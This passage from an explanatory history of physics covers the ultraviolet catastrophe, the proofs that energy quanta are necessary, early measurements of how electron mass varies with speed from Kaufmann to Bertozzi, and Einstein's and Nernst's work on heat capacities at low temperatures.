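Lorentz used the same plate to answer Jeans. Suppose that it stands in a perfectly reflecting enclosure filled with yellow light of the intensity that equipartition requires at 15 °C. The light and the plate are then in equilibrium, so the plate must emit as much yellow light each second as it absorbs, an amount known from experiment. If the light is removed, the plate should go on emitting at the same rate. In an enclosure a metre wide, with the plate covering one wall, it would replace the lost light in less than a millionth of a second. Lorentz assumed that a plate emits equally whether or not light already surrounds it. If that is correct, Jeans's slow emission is inconsistent with the ordinary absorption of light.

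Johannes van der Waals junior raised a technical objection to Lorentz's proof. Many physicists then believed that an electron's mass was entirely electromagnetic. If so, the fields would already determine the electrons' velocities, and one could not use Hamilton's equations in the ordinary way. Lorentz found that leaving out the shortest waves avoids this problem too. Classical physics still fails, because the law already disagrees with experiment in the infrared and visible range, at wavelengths far longer than those he left out.

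### Proofs that some discontinuity is necessary

Equipartition gives the wrong law, but its failure does not show what should replace it. Planck (1910), in *Zur Theorie der Wärmestrahlung*, called Jeans's theory the most satisfactory that existing physics allowed, but rejected it because it contradicts experience. His clue to a replacement was that the correct formula must contain at least two universal constants, while Jeans's has only k. He also dismissed a proposal by the Swiss physicist Walter Ritz to restrict the solutions of Maxwell's equations, because it introduced no new constant. At Solvay, Lorentz remarked that an electron's mass and radius and the speed of light can be combined into a quantity with the same dimensions as h. He nevertheless expected that explaining h would require entirely different ideas, including processes that do not obey Hamilton's equations.

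In *Welche Züge der Lichtquantenhypothese spielen in der Theorie der Wärmestrahlung eine wesentliche Rolle?*, Ehrenfest (1911) asked which features of the quantum hypothesis are needed to explain the measured radiation. One of his conditions for an acceptable theory was that it avoid the "Rayleigh-Jeans-Katastrophe im Ultravioletten", the source of the name ultraviolet catastrophe.

Classical theory gives equal statistical weight to equal ranges of a mode's energy E. Ehrenfest allowed the weight to vary. If the walls of a cavity close in slowly, each mode's energy rises in proportion to its frequency. He proved that the weight can therefore depend only on the ratio q = E/ν. Calling the weight G(q), the average energy of a mode is

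U = ν × ∫ q G(q) e^(−qν/kT) dq ÷ ∫ G(q) e^(−qν/kT) dq.

At very high frequencies the exponential suppresses all but the smallest values of q. If G is proportional to qⁿ at these values, the ratio of the integrals is (n + 1)kT/ν, so U is (n + 1)kT. The classical case is n = 0. Other values of n change the factor multiplying kT, but the energy of a mode still does not fall as its frequency rises. For the total energy to be finite, U must fall faster than 1/ν³. Ehrenfest showed that no continuous distribution of weight can achieve this, even one that rises without limit near zero energy.

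The solution is to give E = 0 a finite weight of its own. The lower integral then gains a constant, so it no longer shrinks to zero with the upper one. The weight of energies just above zero must also vanish faster than q². Physically, some modes must have exactly zero energy, and very small nonzero energies must be extremely unlikely.

Avoiding the catastrophe requires less than Planck had assumed. In one of Ehrenfest's examples, a mode can have zero energy or any energy above a threshold proportional to its frequency. Although the energies above the threshold vary continuously, the theory avoids the catastrophe and agrees with the Rayleigh-Jeans law at long wavelengths. Deriving equal steps of hν requires the exact form of Planck's law, not just a finite total energy.

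The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had been at the Solvay Conference, supplied that part of the argument a few weeks later. He worked backwards from the measured law to the weights. Write β for 1/kT, and Z for the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by e^(−βE). The average energy is then −d(ln Z)/dβ. If this equals hν ÷ (e^(βhν) − 1), as Planck's law requires, integration gives

Z = 1 ÷ (1 − e^(−βhν)) = 1 + e^(−βhν) + e^(−2βhν) + …,

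apart from a constant factor. Only one set of weights produces this sum: equal weights at 0, hν, 2hν and so on, and none anywhere else. Poincaré also proved, independently of Ehrenfest, that any law with a finite total needs a discontinuity. Small errors in the measurements could therefore affect the exact steps but could not bring back continuous energy.

Ehrenfest's paper had little effect. *Paul Ehrenfest on the Necessity of Quanta (1911)* (2004) concludes that most of its readers missed the essential points. Poincaré's proof was more influential and helped to convince Jeans, who publicly accepted the quantum hypothesis in 1913. In his 1914 report, *Radiation and the Quantum-Theory*, Jeans treated heat radiation as the simplest crucial test of whether Newtonian mechanics holds everywhere. Rayleigh was still doubtful. In a letter to the Solvay Conference, quoted by Montambaux, he did not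 object to physicists following up the theory of energy elements but found it hard to accept as a picture of reality.

### The mistaken story about Planck

Many textbooks tell these events in a different order: Rayleigh and Jeans derived a law that predicted infinite energy, physics fell into crisis, and Planck introduced the quantum to escape it. This version is still common. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), a paper about language models, presents the Rayleigh-Jeans law and the catastrophe, then says that Planck "responded" by changing the assumption about how matter exchanges energy with radiation.

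The dates rule out most of this. When Planck presented his formula in October 1900, the only published version of the classical argument was Rayleigh's two-page note, whose complete formula gives a finite total energy. Planck was responding to the failure of Wien's law in the far infrared, where equipartition was right. Montambaux adds that Planck had no reason to worry about high frequencies, because Wien's law worked well there.

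By 1899 Planck needed only the average energy of an oscillator to complete his theory, and equipartition would have immediately given it as kT. Klein finds no sign that he used this result or even knew of it. In 1891 Planck had said that the results of the molecular theory were not worth the ingenuity that Maxwell and Boltzmann had spent on it. Klein thinks it was probably fortunate that Planck did not use equipartition, since a physicist who accepted Rayleigh's reasoning would have found it much harder to get away from classical physics.

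The best evidence for the textbook story that Planck introduced h to avoid the infinite energy predicted by classical physics is a remark in his 1910 paper. The remark shows only that by 1910 he regarded the classical result as a reason to keep h. He wrote that he had been convinced, long before Jeans gave a strict proof, that continuous energy leads inevitably to Jeans's formula, and he added that Rayleigh had reached the formula ten years earlier. He did not say that he had already believed this in 1900, and he mentioned neither Rayleigh's note nor an infinite energy in his papers of 1900 and 1901.

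### Boyer's classical alternative

A few physicists deny that classical physics leads to the Rayleigh-Jeans law at all. The best known is the American Timothy Boyer, who wrote *Blackbody Radiation in Classical Physics* and has defended this view since the late 1960s. Maxwell's equations allow random waves to fill space even at absolute zero. Lorentz and his contemporaries assumed that there were none. Boyer assumes that this zero-point radiation exists and that, in keeping with relativity, it looks the same to every observer moving at a constant velocity. Its energy per mode must then be proportional to frequency. He writes it as hν/2, and chooses h to fit the measured force between uncharged metal plates placed very close together. At temperature T the average energy of a mode becomes

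hν/2 + hν ÷ (e^(hν/kT) − 1),

and the part that depends on temperature is Planck's law. The energy of each mode varies continuously. The proofs of Ehrenfest and Poincaré do not exclude this, because they assume that the probability of a given energy follows the Boltzmann distribution, which in Boyer's theory is true only for slow modes.

The total zero-point energy is also infinite, and it grows faster with frequency than the Rayleigh-Jeans energy. Boyer replies that experiments detect only changes in it and that ordinary quantum theory has the same infinite term. Introducing h through an assumption about the zero-point radiation is also no worse than Planck's own procedure.

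The main objection concerns the charged particles in a black body, which absorb radiation at some frequencies and emit it at others, and must leave Planck's spectrum unchanged. In the 1980s the physicists Blanco, Pesquera and Santos calculated that classical particles that obey relativity and move under a wide range of forces reach equilibrium with the Rayleigh-Jeans spectrum instead. Boyer answers that most of those forces are not consistent with relativity, and that only purely electromagnetic systems are a fair test. But nobody has derived Planck's law from a detailed calculation for such a system in general, and most physicists think the classical explanation has failed.

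## Electrons near the speed of light, 1901 to 1964

In Newton's mechanics, a body has the same mass at every speed. In 1901 Walter Kaufmann, a physicist in Göttingen, reported measurements showing that electrons moving at roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the speed of light were much harder to deflect than this rule allows. Physicists soon agreed that the rule fails at such speeds, but they took much longer to establish what should replace it. For several years, the results of the most careful experiment fitted the wrong formula better than the right one.

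### A charge in two fields

An electric field E exerts a force eE on an electron of charge e, whatever the electron's speed v. A magnetic field B exerts a force evB on an electron moving across it, at right angles to both the field and the motion. This force changes the electron's direction but not its speed, so the electron moves in a circle. Setting evB equal to mv²/r, the force needed to keep a mass m on a circle of radius r, gives r = mv/eB.

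A narrow beam of electrons passes through both fields and then hits a photographic plate. For small deflections, the magnetic field moves the spot by a distance z proportional to e/mv, and the electric field moves it by a distance y proportional to e/mv². A faster electron spends less time in both fields, but only the magnetic force increases with speed, so the electric deflection has an extra v in the denominator. The ratio z/y is proportional to v, so it gives the speed, and z²/y is proportional to e/m.

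If every electron has the same charge and mass, z²/y is the same for all of them. A beam of mixed speeds should then leave a parabola on the plate, with the fastest electrons landing closest to the point an undeflected beam would hit.

Before 1900 physicists could test this only with cathode rays, the streams of electrons that a high voltage produces in an evacuated tube. The electrons moved at between a fifth and a third of the speed of light. According to relativity, an electron's effective mass is 2 per cent above its rest value at the lower speed and 6 per cent above it at the higher. Reaching 90 per cent of the speed of light takes about 660,000 volts, far more than such tubes used.

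Radioactive substances emit much faster electrons without any voltage. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and part of the radiation, then called Becquerel rays and now beta rays, was later found to consist of electrons. These rays passed through solids much more easily than cathode rays did, and magnets bent them much less. Cathode rays also penetrated more and bent less as they got faster, so Kaufmann expected the new rays to move at nearly the speed of light.

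### Kaufmann's photographic plate

Kaufmann described the experiment in *The magnetic and electrical deflectability of the Bequerel rays* (1901). He put a grain of radium bromide about a millimetre long at the bottom of a small brass box. About 2 centimetres above it, a hole let through a beam half a millimetre wide, and the photographic plate was another 2 centimetres above the hole. The box stood in a vacuum between the poles of an electromagnet. On the way to the hole, the electrons passed between two brass plates 1.5 millimetres apart, which supplied the electric field. The electric and magnetic fields pointed in the same direction, so they deflected the beam at right angles to each other.

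Radium emits electrons at many different speeds. Other experimenters had found this a nuisance, but Kaufmann used it to record the whole range as a curve in a single exposure.

His 2,000-volt battery was too weak to deflect the fastest electrons measurably. He therefore built a motor-driven switch that charged four Leyden jars (early capacitors) side by side and then connected them end to end, which quadrupled the voltage. The switch repeated this cycle to charge a fifth jar, which kept the brass plates at 6,750 volts. Each exposure lasted four days. Halfway through, he reversed the electric field, so the image had two mirror-image branches. The electric deflection was half the distance between them. The images were faint, but he could measure them to about a twentieth of a millimetre.

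The table gives Kaufmann's five points. The third column shows where electrons of constant mass would have landed, calculated by the parabola rule from the point for the slowest electrons.

| Magnetic deflection (mm) | Electric deflection (mm) | Electric deflection for constant mass (mm) | Speed (share of the speed of light) | e/m (10¹¹ coulombs per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.88 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.79 | 1.31 |
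| 5.76 | 1.57 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 4.61 | 1.18 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 3.48 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 2.71 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

For slow cathode rays e/m was 1.87 in the same units. Kaufmann considered the fastest point too uncertain to use in his calculations, but even without it e/m fell by 41 per cent between 0.79 and 0.91 of the speed of light. He had only two usable plates, and the electric field had stayed completely constant for only one. The other plate differed from it by 3 to 5 per cent, far too little to account for the fall.

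The experiment measures only the ratio of charge to mass. Physicists attributed the change in this ratio to the mass, because in electrodynamics the charge stays the same at every speed. By Kaufmann's figures, an electron at 0.91 of the speed of light had about 2.4 times the mass of a slow one. These values are only approximate, because he made a mistake in calculating the curves that he corrected in 1902. The mistake does not affect the departure from a parabola, which appears in the measured deflections themselves.

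### Real and apparent mass

Electromagnetic theory had given physicists a reason to expect something like this. In 1881 J. J. Thomson pointed out that a moving charge produces a magnetic field, which contains energy. Speeding up the charge means supplying this energy too, so the charge resists acceleration as if it had extra mass. In 1897 George Searle calculated the field energy of a fast-moving charged sphere and found that it becomes infinite at the speed of light.

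Physicists called this extra resistance the "apparent" mass, and the constant mass of Newton's mechanics the "real" mass. When a charge accelerates, its own field pulls back on it. If one counts this pull as another force, Newton's second law can still hold with a constant real mass. In *Electromagnetic Models of the Electron* (2004), Janssen and Mecklenburg describe the physics of these years as a hybrid theory, with Newton's laws for matter and Maxwell's for the fields.

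Kaufmann wanted to know how much of the electron's mass was real. He fitted his four better points to a constant real mass plus an apparent mass that grew according to Searle's formula. In the best fit, the real mass of a slow electron was about three times its apparent mass. The fit reproduced the four points to within 3.5 per cent, and its value of e/m for slow electrons differed by only 5 per cent from the one measured in cathode rays.

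Despite this agreement, Kaufmann had used the wrong formula. Max Abraham, a theorist also in Göttingen, showed in 1902 that a charge's field resists a push along the direction of motion (the longitudinal mass) more strongly than a push from the side (the transverse mass). Kaufmann's fields pushed the electrons sideways, but his formula was for the longitudinal mass. It fitted the data because he could adjust the share of real mass. He had warned that an error of 10 per cent in the constants for the magnetic deflection would make the real mass "vanishingly small".

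Abraham's formula for the transverse mass left the electron with no real mass. Kaufmann repeated the experiment with radium chloride from Marie and Pierre Curie and concluded in 1902 that the electron's mass was entirely electromagnetic. *Variation of Mass with Velocity* (2012) quotes his statement that "the dependence is exactly represented by Abraham's formula".

Abraham welcomed this because he hoped to derive all of physics from electrodynamics. If matter has no mass of its own, Newton's second law reduces to the condition that the outside force on an electron and the force from its own field add up to zero. On this view, Newton's mechanics had seemed fundamental only because nobody had made charges move fast enough to see how their fields behaved.

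### Rigid and contracting electrons

The apparent mass depends on the electron's shape, so Abraham had to assume one. He chose a rigid sphere with its charge spread evenly over the surface. *Electromagnetic Mass Models in General Theory of Relativity* (2007) gives his estimate of its radius as about 10⁻¹³ centimetres. If β stands for v/c, the electron's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and m₀ for its mass at rest, the transverse mass is

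m = m₀ × (3/4β²) × [((1 + β²)/2β) × ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − 1] = m₀(1 + 2β²/5 + 9β⁴/35 + …).

Hendrik Lorentz assumed instead that a moving electron contracts in its direction of motion. He needed this to explain why Michelson and Morley had found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether. In 1904 he obtained a simpler formula:

m = m₀/√(1 − β²) = m₀(1 + β²/2 + 3β⁴/8 + …).

The quantity 1/√(1 − β²) is the Lorentz factor, usually written γ. The table compares the two formulas with Newton's constant mass.

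| Speed (β) | Newton | Abraham | Lorentz | Lorentz above Abraham by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.038 | 1.048 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.120 | 1.155 | 3.1% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.295 | 1.400 | 8.1% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.467 | 1.667 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.816 | 2.294 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2.217 | 3.203 | 44% |

For electrons at half the speed of light, a mass measurement accurate to 5 per cent easily rules out Newton's value but cannot distinguish between Abraham's and Lorentz's. The gap between the two formulas widens at higher speeds, but the speed has to be known very accurately. If an electron thought to be moving at 0.90 of the speed of light is really moving at 0.945, an error of 5 per cent, its Lorentz factor is 3.06 and not 2.29. This change is larger than the difference between the formulas at 0.90. In 1901 Kaufmann had claimed an accuracy of no better than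 about 5 per cent for his absolute values. Lorentz showed, to his own surprise, that his new formula fitted Kaufmann's published data as well as Abraham's did.

Janssen and Mecklenburg stress that Abraham and Lorentz had incompatible aims. A purely electromagnetic electron that contracts is unstable, because the parts of its charge repel one another. In 1905 Henri Poincaré added an outside pressure to hold it together, but the pressure was not electromagnetic. Physicists could explain why the Earth's motion was undetectable or reduce everything to electrodynamics, but not both. Alfred Bucherer and Paul Langevin independently proposed an electron that contracts in its direction of motion and widens sideways, so that its volume stays the same. Its predictions were closer to Abraham's than to Lorentz's.

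### Einstein's derivation

In 1905 Einstein reached the same dependence on speed without assuming anything about the electron's shape. He started from the principles that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity relative to one another, and that light travels at the same speed c whether or not its source is moving.

One can derive the Lorentz factor from a clock in which light bounces between two mirrors a distance d apart. For someone travelling with the clock, the light takes a time t′ = d/c to cross. For someone who sees the clock move at speed v at right angles to the line between the mirrors, the light follows a longer, slanting path. If it takes a time t, the light covers ct while the clock moves vt, so by Pythagoras's theorem

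(ct)² = d² + (vt)², and therefore t = (d/c)/√(1 − v²/c²) = γt′.

Now take an electron flying through the laboratory at speed v and give it a slight sideways push. For an observer flying alongside, the electron is almost at rest, so Newton's law holds and a force F′ produces a sideways acceleration a′ = F′/m₀. In the laboratory the electron moves the same distance sideways, but every interval of time is γ times as long. Acceleration is distance divided by time squared, so the laboratory value is a′/γ². By Maxwell's equations, the sideways force measured in the laboratory is F′/γ. Dividing force by acceleration gives

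(F′/γ) ÷ (a′/γ²) = γF′/a′ = γm₀,

which is Lorentz's formula. Einstein's own paper had a slightly different expression for the transverse mass, because he kept Newton's definition of force. Kaufmann pointed out the discrepancy and Max Planck corrected it, according to Potters (2019), in *Heuristics versus Norms*.

The electron's charge and structure do not appear in the result, so it should hold for any body, including one with no charge. This removed the defence that Newton's law was still correct for real mass and that only the electron's field caused the deviations. In Einstein's theory a body's momentum is γm₀v and its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)m₀c², which reduce to Newton's expressions at low speed. Most physicists today reserve "mass" for m₀ and say that momentum grows faster than speed, but the experimenters of the time said that mass increased with speed.

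### Kaufmann's results of 1905

To decide between the models, Kaufmann made more precise measurements and published them in late 1905. He compared them with the predictions in three ways, using the shape of the curve, the ratio of charge to mass, and the electric deflection. Lorentz's formula fit worst each time. Kaufmann was the first physicist to discuss Einstein's new theory in print, and he saw that it started from different ideas but made the same prediction as Lorentz's. *Variation of Mass with Velocity* recounts that he concluded the measurements counted against Lorentz's basic assumption and therefore against Einstein's too. He believed the attempt to base physics on the principle of relativity had failed.

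Lorentz took this seriously. He wrote to Poincaré in March 1906 that he was at the end of his Latin, meaning he did not know what else to try.

Planck reanalyzed Kaufmann's measurements. He had already worked out a mechanics based on relativity, arguing that such a simple and general idea deserved to be followed as far as possible even if an experiment seemed to contradict it. Kaufmann had simplified his analysis by converting the measured deflections into very small ones. Planck instead calculated the electrons' full paths for nine points. He found that Kaufmann had made no mistake in his calculations and that Abraham's theory was still closer to the data.

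But Potters explains that Planck did not accept this as a victory for Abraham, because Abraham's formula also missed the measurements, by an amount that was not small compared with Lorentz's error. Its better fit was therefore not strong evidence for it. Planck also found that the data implied that some electrons were moving faster than light, which neither theory allows. This pointed to a fault in the apparatus or in the assumptions about the fields.

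Planck suggested using cathode rays. They are slower, so the formulas differ less, but experimenters know the voltage that produced them, which gives a third measured quantity to check the two deflections against. Einstein had proposed a different experiment with cathode rays in August 1906, adding that he could not do it himself and hoped some physicist would take an interest.

Einstein discussed Kaufmann's results in a review article the following year. He wrote that the agreement with relativity might seem satisfactory given how difficult the experiment was, but conceded that the deviations were systematic and well outside Kaufmann's limits of error. More varied measurements would be needed to show whether the deviations came from an unnoticed error or from a fault in the theory. He thought the theories of Abraham and Bucherer were probably wrong even though they fitted the data better,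 because their assumptions about the moving electron did not follow from any theory that covered a wider range of phenomena.

This reply carries some risk, because people can use it to protect any attractive theory from unwelcome data. But Einstein did say what kind of evidence would count against him, and Planck had found a problem in the data that did not depend on preferring relativity.

### Bucherer's velocity filter and its critics

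Adolf Bestelmeyer had meanwhile used electric and magnetic fields to select electrons of one speed. When the fields are at right angles to each other, they can push an electron in opposite directions. The two forces cancel at only one speed, so only electrons with that speed travel straight. In 1907 Bestelmeyer used this method to measure cathode rays moving at up to 0.3 times the speed of light. His values of e/m differed considerably from Kaufmann's but were not accurate enough to decide between the theories.

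In 1908 Bucherer applied the same principle to the electrons from radium. He put the source at the centre of two silvered glass discs only a quarter of a millimetre apart, with about 500 volts between them and a magnetic field of 140 gauss parallel to their surfaces. An electron travelling at an angle α to the magnetic field avoids hitting a disc only if the forces balance, which requires

v = E/(B sin α).

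With these values, an electron leaving at right angles to the magnetic field must travel at about 0.48 times the speed of light, and one leaving at 37 degrees to the field must travel at about 0.79 times the speed of light. An electron's direction therefore gives its speed. Outside the discs, only the magnetic field acts on the electrons. It bends their paths before they reach a photographic film, and the amount of bending gives e/m.

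Bucherer then multiplied each value of e/m by the factor in Lorentz's formula, and separately by the factor in Abraham's. The correct formula should turn all the measurements into the same number, the ratio for an electron at rest. Lorentz's formula gave nearly the same number in all five runs, while Abraham's gave numbers that clearly drifted with speed. Bucherer announced that he had confirmed the principle of relativity, and Einstein and Lorentz were delighted.

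Bucherer had not started out as a supporter of relativity. He recalled in 1909 that he had earlier looked for a theory that kept Maxwell's equations but agreed with Kaufmann's measurements, and had altered the force that a field exerts on a moving electron to get one. His result therefore contradicted both his own model of the electron and his attempt to accommodate Kaufmann.

Bestelmeyer argued that one experiment could not establish such an important law, and that Bucherer should have published much fuller records and an analysis of errors. He also suspected that electrons for which the forces did not quite balance were passing through the gap and distorting the image. In *Bemerkungen zu der Abhandlung Hrn. A. H. Bucherers*, Bestelmeyer pointed out that the crossed-field method allows electrons of every speed to follow the same path. Under certain conditions, the measured change of mass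 with speed then does not depend on the dimensions of the apparatus, and the experimenter needs to measure only a current and a voltage. Recording many speeds as a single curve gives up this advantage, and he doubted that the gain was worth it. Bucherer replied, and the two men argued in print until 1910.

### When the evidence became good enough

Other experimenters used slower electrons. In 1909 Karl Erich Hupka measured cathode rays at about half the speed of light by the shift in the shadow that two fine wires cast on a screen. His result agreed with Lorentz and Einstein, but he did not consider it final. Günther Neumann took over Bucherer's apparatus and improved it to meet Bestelmeyer's objections. In 1914 he reported agreement with Lorentz's formula between 0.4 and 0.7 of the speed of light. Between 0.7 and 0.8 his measurements deviated from it, which he attributed to uncertainties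 in the instruments. In 1915 Charles-Eugène Guye and Charles Lavanchy in Geneva photographed cathode rays at 0.25 to 0.5 of the speed of light and also found good agreement with the formula.

Many physicists regarded these last two experiments as conclusive, and Lorentz wrote in 1915 that the only objection to the contracting electron and the principle of relativity had very probably been removed. But the two formulas differ by only 0.7 to 3 per cent in Guye and Lavanchy's range and by 2 to 8 per cent in Neumann's, so an unnoticed error of a few per cent could have reversed the result.

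In 1938 C. T. Zahn and A. A. Spees re-examined the early experiments and argued that many of the assumptions behind them, about both the electrons and the apparatus, had been wrong or imprecise. They held that the measurements of Kaufmann, Bucherer and Neumann showed that an electron's mass increases with speed, but were not good enough to decide between Abraham's formula and Lorentz's.

If Zahn and Spees are right, physicists accepted the correct formula before the deflection experiments had established it. The historian Michel Janssen suspects that they accepted it mainly because of theory and only claimed to rely on the measurements. Potters disagrees, because Planck worked through Kaufmann's data in detail, and because the experiments forced the supporters of relativity to develop their mechanics. The dates partly support Janssen, since Max von Laue published the first textbook on relativity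 in 1911, while Bucherer's result was still in dispute. But Lorentz's despair in 1906 shows that at least one leading theorist was prepared to give up a theory because of a measurement.

Support also came from spectral lines. Arnold Sommerfeld had used the relativistic expressions for energy and momentum to explain why some hydrogen lines are really groups of closely spaced lines. In 1917 Karl Glitscher showed that Abraham's formula did not give the observed spacing. A deflection experiment reached the necessary precision only in 1940, when M. M. Rogers and colleagues selected three groups of electrons from radioactive decay, each with a sharply defined energy. They measured the deflection of each group in an electric field between curved plates and combined this with earlier magnetic measurements. All three results agreed with Lorentz's formula to within 1 per cent.

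Newton's constant mass had been untenable since 1901, because its error was much larger than any uncertainty in the apparatus. At 0.9 of the speed of light, an electron's true mass is 129 per cent above Newton's value but only 26 per cent above Abraham's. A measurement could therefore rule out constant mass even if it was far too rough to identify the correct law.

### Bertozzi's timing experiment

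In deflection experiments, physicists infer an electron's speed from its path through electric and magnetic fields. In 1964 William Bertozzi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a more direct test, which he also filmed for students. He gave electrons a known kinetic energy and timed them over a measured distance.

Genesee Community College's *The Ultimate Speed*, a laboratory exercise based on the film, describes the method. A hot wire gave off electrons, and a Van de Graaff generator accelerated them with a very high voltage, which determined their kinetic energy. Bertozzi sent the electrons in short bursts down a tube 8.4 metres long. An oscilloscope showed one pulse when a burst started down the tube and another when it hit an aluminium target at the far end. For the two highest energies, a linear accelerator gave the electrons additional energy.

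In two of the runs, Bertozzi measured how much the electrons heated the target, and the heat confirmed their energy. He made this check because a field might push less effectively on a fast particle, in which case the electrons would not have received the full energy.

At 0.5 MeV, the energy that an electron gains from half a million volts, the two theories already disagree strongly. The rest energy of an electron, m₀c², is 0.511 MeV. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, K = ½m₀v², gives

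v/c = √(2K/m₀c²) = √(1.0/0.511) = 1.40.

In relativity K = (γ − 1)m₀c², so γ = 1 + 0.5/0.511 = 1.98. Solving the definition of γ for the speed gives

v/c = √(1 − 1/γ²) = √(1 − 0.255) = 0.86.

The electrons should therefore cover the 8.4 metres in 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) according to Newton and in 32.5 according to relativity. Bertozzi measured 32.3.

| Kinetic energy (MeV) | Speed by Newton (v/c) | Speed by relativity (v/c) | Measured speed (v/c) |
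|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.863 | 0.867 |
| 1.0 | 1.98 | 0.941 | 0.910 |
| 1.5 | 2.42 | 0.967 | 0.960 |
| 4.5 | 4.20 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| 15 | 7.66 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

Between the first run and the last, Bertozzi increased the energy of the electrons thirtyfold. By Newton's formula they should have become five and a half times as fast, but their speed rose by only 15 per cent. His results differ from relativity by at most 3 per cent, at 1 MeV, and a timing error of one nanosecond would account for that. Abraham's theory of a rigid electron fits the measurements less well. Searle's expression for the field energy, which Kaufmann had used in 1901, gives such an electron 0.90 of the speed of light at 0.5 MeV and 0.98 at 1 MeV.

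## The quantum account of low-temperature heat capacities, 1907 to 1927

By 1906 physicists had known for more than thirty years that diamond's heat capacity is much lower than equipartition requires. Planck's formula for the average energy of an oscillator had been available for six years, and Einstein was the first to use it to explain the low value. His theory brought the quantum into the study of ordinary matter, but by 1911 measurements at still lower temperatures showed that its predictions were wrong at those temperatures.

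### Einstein's formula

Planck had applied his energy elements only to oscillators that exchange energy with radiation. Klein (1965) describes in *Einstein, Specific Heats, and the Early Quantum Theory* how Einstein derived Planck's average energy, hν ÷ (e^(hν/kT) − 1), in November 1906 by allowing an oscillator only the energies 0, hν, 2hν and so on.

He then asked whether the vibrating atoms of an ordinary solid could follow a different rule. If Planck's theory "strikes to the heart of the matter", he wrote, the classical theory of heat should disagree with experiment in other areas too, and he thought heat capacities were one of them.

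Einstein assumed that every atom in a solid vibrates independently, in three directions, at a single frequency ν. A mole of atoms then has 3R/k oscillators. Write θ for hν/k, which is a temperature. The energy of the solid is

U = 3Rθ ÷ (e^(θ/T) − 1),

and differentiating it with respect to T gives the heat capacity:

C = 3R × (θ/T)² × e^(θ/T) ÷ (e^(θ/T) − 1)².

When T is much larger than θ, the molar heat capacity approaches the Dulong-Petit value 3R. When T is much smaller than θ, it approaches 3R(θ/T)² e^(−θ/T), which falls rapidly towards zero as T decreases. Physicists call θ the characteristic temperature of the vibration, because below it the vibration no longer takes up its classical share of heat.

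The formula has only one adjustable constant. Einstein chose it to match Weber's measurement on diamond at 331.3 K, which made θ about 1,325 K. At that temperature θ/T is 4, so the heat capacity as a share of 3R is

16 × 54.6 ÷ 53.6² = 0.30.

The table compares the formula with Weber's other measurements.

| Temperature (K) | Weber's measurement (share of 3R) | Einstein's formula (share of 3R) |
|---|---|---|
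| 222 | 13% | 9% |
| 284 | 23% | 21% |
| 331 | 31% | 30% |
| 359 | 36% | 36% |
| 479 | 55% | 55% |
| 880 | 89% | 83% |
| 1,258 | 92% | 91% |

Einstein wrote in *Theory of Specific Heat* that the points "almost lie on the curve". His formula was much more accurate outside the range used to fit it than Weber's 1872 formula was. At 880 K, Einstein's value is 6 per cent too low, while Weber's is 29 per cent too high. Einstein's formula fits worst at the coldest point, where its value is more than a quarter too low.

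The theory also explains why lead obeys the Dulong-Petit rule at room temperature and diamond does not. An atom of mass m held by a spring of stiffness α vibrates with a frequency of √(α/m) ÷ 2π. Stiffness and mass cancel out in the equipartition theorem, but here they determine θ. Pais, in *Einstein and the quantum theory* (1979), gives about 70 K for lead, so diamond's value is 19 times as high. A lead atom is 17 times as heavy as a carbon atom, which accounts for a factor of about 4. The remaining difference implies that the bonds in diamond are about twenty times as stiff. At 300 K lead has more than 99 per cent of its classical heat capacity, and by Einstein's formula diamond has 24 per cent.

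Einstein also removed a second difficulty. The physicist Paul Drude had shown from the optical properties of solids that their atoms contain electrons that vibrate at ultraviolet frequencies. Equipartition implied that each of these vibrations should add R to the heat capacity per mole, making it far larger than 3R. In Einstein's theory, a vibration contributes nearly its full share at room temperature if its wavelength is longer than about 50 micrometres, and almost nothing if its wavelength is shorter than a few micrometres, as ultraviolet wavelengths are.

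Einstein did not expect his theory to match measurements exactly. In *Theory of Specific Heat* he noted that solids expand when heated, that metals contain freely moving particles which also take up heat, and that the frequency of a vibration probably changes with temperature. But he predicted that the heat capacity of every solid, including those that obeyed Dulong and Petit's rule at room temperature, would become very small at low enough temperatures.

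### Nernst's low-temperature measurements

Walther Nernst, a physical chemist in Berlin, was already planning the necessary measurements for another purpose. Chemists wanted to use heat measurements to calculate which reactions would take place and how far they would go. Wagner (2005) recounts that Julius Thomsen and Marcellin Berthelot had equated the driving force of a reaction with the heat it gives off. Thermodynamics adds a second term that depends on the change in entropy, but leaves a constant in that term undetermined.

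In December 1905 Nernst proposed that the entropy differences between all states of a substance disappear at absolute zero. This fixes the constant, and physicists later developed the idea into the third law of thermodynamics. To use it, a chemist must calculate the entropy a substance gains as it warms from absolute zero by summing C/T over small steps in temperature. Because of the division by T, a small error in the heat capacity matters much more at 20 K than at 300 K.

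Nernst had almost no data on heat capacities at low temperatures. Earlier experimenters had mostly measured averages over wide temperature ranges, which hide any rapid change within the range. In 1906 Nernst provisionally assumed that the heat capacity of every element falls to about a quarter of the Dulong-Petit value at absolute zero, and admitted that this assumption was unsatisfactory.

Nernst and his co-workers therefore developed a calorimeter that measured the heat capacity at a definite temperature. They hung the sample in an evacuated glass vessel, so that it exchanged little heat with its surroundings, and cooled the vessel with liquid air or, later, liquid hydrogen. A platinum wire around the sample served as the heater and, because its electrical resistance depends on its temperature, also as the thermometer. A short burst of current supplied a known amount of heat, which warmed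 the sample by a degree or two.

In February 1910 Nernst reported that the heat capacities of many elements and compounds fell sharply between room temperature and that of liquid air. He wrote that "one gets the impression that the specific heats are converging to zero", as Einstein's theory required. The heat capacity of lead had hardly changed over this range, but it also fell at the lower temperatures reached with liquid hydrogen, from 95 per cent of the Dulong-Petit value at 90 K to half at 23 K.

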